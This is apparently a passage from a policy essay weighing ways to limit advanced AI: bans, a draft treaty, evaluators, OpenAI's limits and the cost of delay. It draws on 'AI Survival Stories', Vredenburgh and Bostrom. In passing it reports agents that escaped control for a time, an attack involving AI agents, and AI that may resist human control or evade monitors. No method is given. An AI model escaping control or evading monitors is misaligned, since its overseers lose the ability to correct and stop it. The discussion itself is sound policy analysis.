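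### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, begins with an argument that has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle | What it suggests people should do |
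|---|---|---|
| The science proves too hard | Money and talent keep producing more capable systems | Very little |
| Humanity bans the research | Everyone must agree, though each would gain by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| AI's goals keep it from destroying us | AI may compete for resources and resist human control | Give AI reasons to cooperate |
| People detect and disable dangerous AI | Safety measures can't be perfectly reliable | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

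Each of the four possibilities is a separate layer of protection, and one is enough. If each had an even chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that all four failed would be about 6 percent. To lower that to one in 10,000, an optimist would have to be 90 percent confident in each. The danger would be greater than these figures if a single cause, such as a sudden jump in AI ability, could defeat several layers at once.

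Cappelen and colleagues say this approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. That burden is fair if it means giving their reasons and probabilities, but not if it means proving that one particular layer will hold, because a person can reasonably expect to survive without knowing which layer will save her.

In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that whether the precautionary principle would lead to a ban depends on how many decisions regulators judge together. As with Stefánsson's farm chemicals, each new model may fall below the threshold for precaution even though the whole series would exceed it.

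Vredenburgh argues that habits and politics will probably decide whether to judge one model or all of them, because the principle doesn't specify. Governments have been slow to act on climate change, and she doubts that they will take a longer view of AI. Her point favours limiting the speed of progress over approving models one at a time, since a speed limit applies to the whole series.

She also objects that the four ways to survive fit a sudden takeover better than a gradual decline. Banks, armies and governments could come to depend on interconnected AI systems, and an ordinary shock could then bring them all down. Before the financial crisis, banks similarly ran down their reserves for years without an obvious disaster to warn regulators. Limits on superintelligence wouldn't prevent such a collapse, because weaker systems could cause it. Regulators would have to test how well whole institutions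 cope with failure, much as central banks now test commercial banks.

Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees, but points out that a regulator who kept safety rules weak, hoping for an accident that leads to a ban, would be using the victims as a mere means. The Hugging Face attack was an accident, and it led to pauses. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill after it and several similar incidents, but Congress has not passed a ban.

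### Who would enforce a ban?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines that people could make nuclear bombs at home from common materials. Cities would not last long, even if very few people wanted to make one.

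Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. In an extreme case, preventing it might mean fitting everyone with a device that constantly sends video and sound to monitoring centres. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now. He warns that a government could use it for oppression and, if it could watch everybody, might never lose power, so the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

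Enforcing a limit on AI would take less surveillance at first, because the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few large data centres are easier to inspect than every kitchen. But this advantage may not last. If better methods cut the computing a system needs by half each year, one that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> in four years, which is below even the treaty's limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller computers, or stop researchers from developing better methods. The draft treaty restricts research for this reason, and enforcing that restriction means monitoring what scientists work on.

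The American bill would also give one department a lot of power. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that officials could inspect advanced models, order companies to disconnect or disable them, and refuse permission to release them. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders replies that AI already gives a handful of companies far too much power, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Both dangers are real, so a fair comparison has to weigh the power officials would gain under the law against the power companies would have without it.

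### The proposals compared

All the proposals describe a similar mechanism of harm, in which people lose control of AI systems too capable to stop. They differ in how early they would intervene and in what people would have to give up.

| | Evaluators and pacing | OpenAI's limits | Bans on superintelligence | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that matters most | Agents have already escaped control for a time | Developers can't always monitor their agents | Forecasts about much more capable AI | The same forecasts, and signs of a race between states |
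| Main counter-risk | False reassurance | Limits that suit the companies | Development moves abroad | Surveillance and conflict with states outside it |
| Cost | Weeks or months of delay | Longer delay if monitoring improves slowly | Benefits that only superintelligence could bring | Those benefits and most new large models |
| Milder alternative | Better containment alone | Fixed waiting periods | Approval of each model | Bans by individual states |
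| What would end or change it | Evaluators' findings | Better monitoring | Consensus and public support for the 2025 call, a new law for the bill | Confidence that development is safe |

Using evaluators passes these tests easily, because it gives up little of AI's benefit, it addresses something that has already happened, and companies can change the arrangement if it doesn't work. Most critics complain that Amodei's programme is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. It also reports a warning from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably tell what a model might later do.

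The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has similar doubts. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could technically comply with a rule on risk reports without being candid, and that evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. These are reasons to strengthen the checks, because a government that relies on weak checks may be less careful than one that knows it has no information.

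OpenAI's first limit fits the evidence from Hugging Face well, since OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents. The choice of measure is more doubtful. One suggestion is to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model could get better at predicting text without becoming more dangerous, or become more dangerous because someone gave it better tools. Companies also benefit from a limit that their own next model can meet, so outsiders would need to set the limit or at least check it.

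The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models arguably do that already, so the ban could apply to products that many millions of people use, which would be disproportionate to the danger from those products. Banning only the bill's other category, systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, would fit the aim better, but regulators would then need a reliable test for that ability.

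The ban also lacks a condition for ending it, although Congress could always repeal the law. The 2025 call is better on this point because it specifies what would have to change, as does the scientists' call not to create mirror bacteria. But people would lose little without those bacteria, while nobody knows how many of AI's benefits would require superintelligence.

### Where the answer depends on the facts

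How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much safer it would make people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a two-year delay would allow 20 million deaths, or 0.25 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

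To justify a two-year delay, someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent needs to believe only that the safety work done in that time would remove a fortieth of it. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject the delay even if it removed all of the risk. Bengio similarly says it may be better to find the cure for cancer a bit later than to risk everyone's life. An 80-year ban would allow 800 million deaths on these figures, so it would be much harder to justify unless weaker AI could prevent most of them.

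Delay also helps only if people use it well. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of capable agents. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can study the problem without first building something more dangerous, though a short delay would achieve less if the worst behaviour appears only in much stronger systems.

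The behaviour of other countries matters most in judging the bill. If China kept developing AI, an American ban might only change who builds superintelligence first. Amodei gives this as one reason for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country, because an effective treaty would answer the objection that a pause is infeasible but not the objection that it is undesirable.

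So far neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump refused and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than a treaty but would give each some information about the other's problems. A treaty that left out a major power might have to rely on threats of sabotage, which carry the same danger of starting a war.

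The hardest disagreement is about whether people could recover from the first serious loss of control. If it is likely to be damaging but recoverable, evaluators, speed limits and stronger defences are proportionate, and governments can tighten them after each failure. If it might be permanent, the restrictions have to be in place before anyone builds a system that could cause it, as with the first mirror organism. The Hugging Face attack was recoverable, but that is only weak evidence about a more capable swarm. Researchers could learn more by testing whether they can detect and stop current agents that are trying to evade them. If they often failed, the case for stricter limits on more capable systems would grow, even without an agreed probability of extinction.
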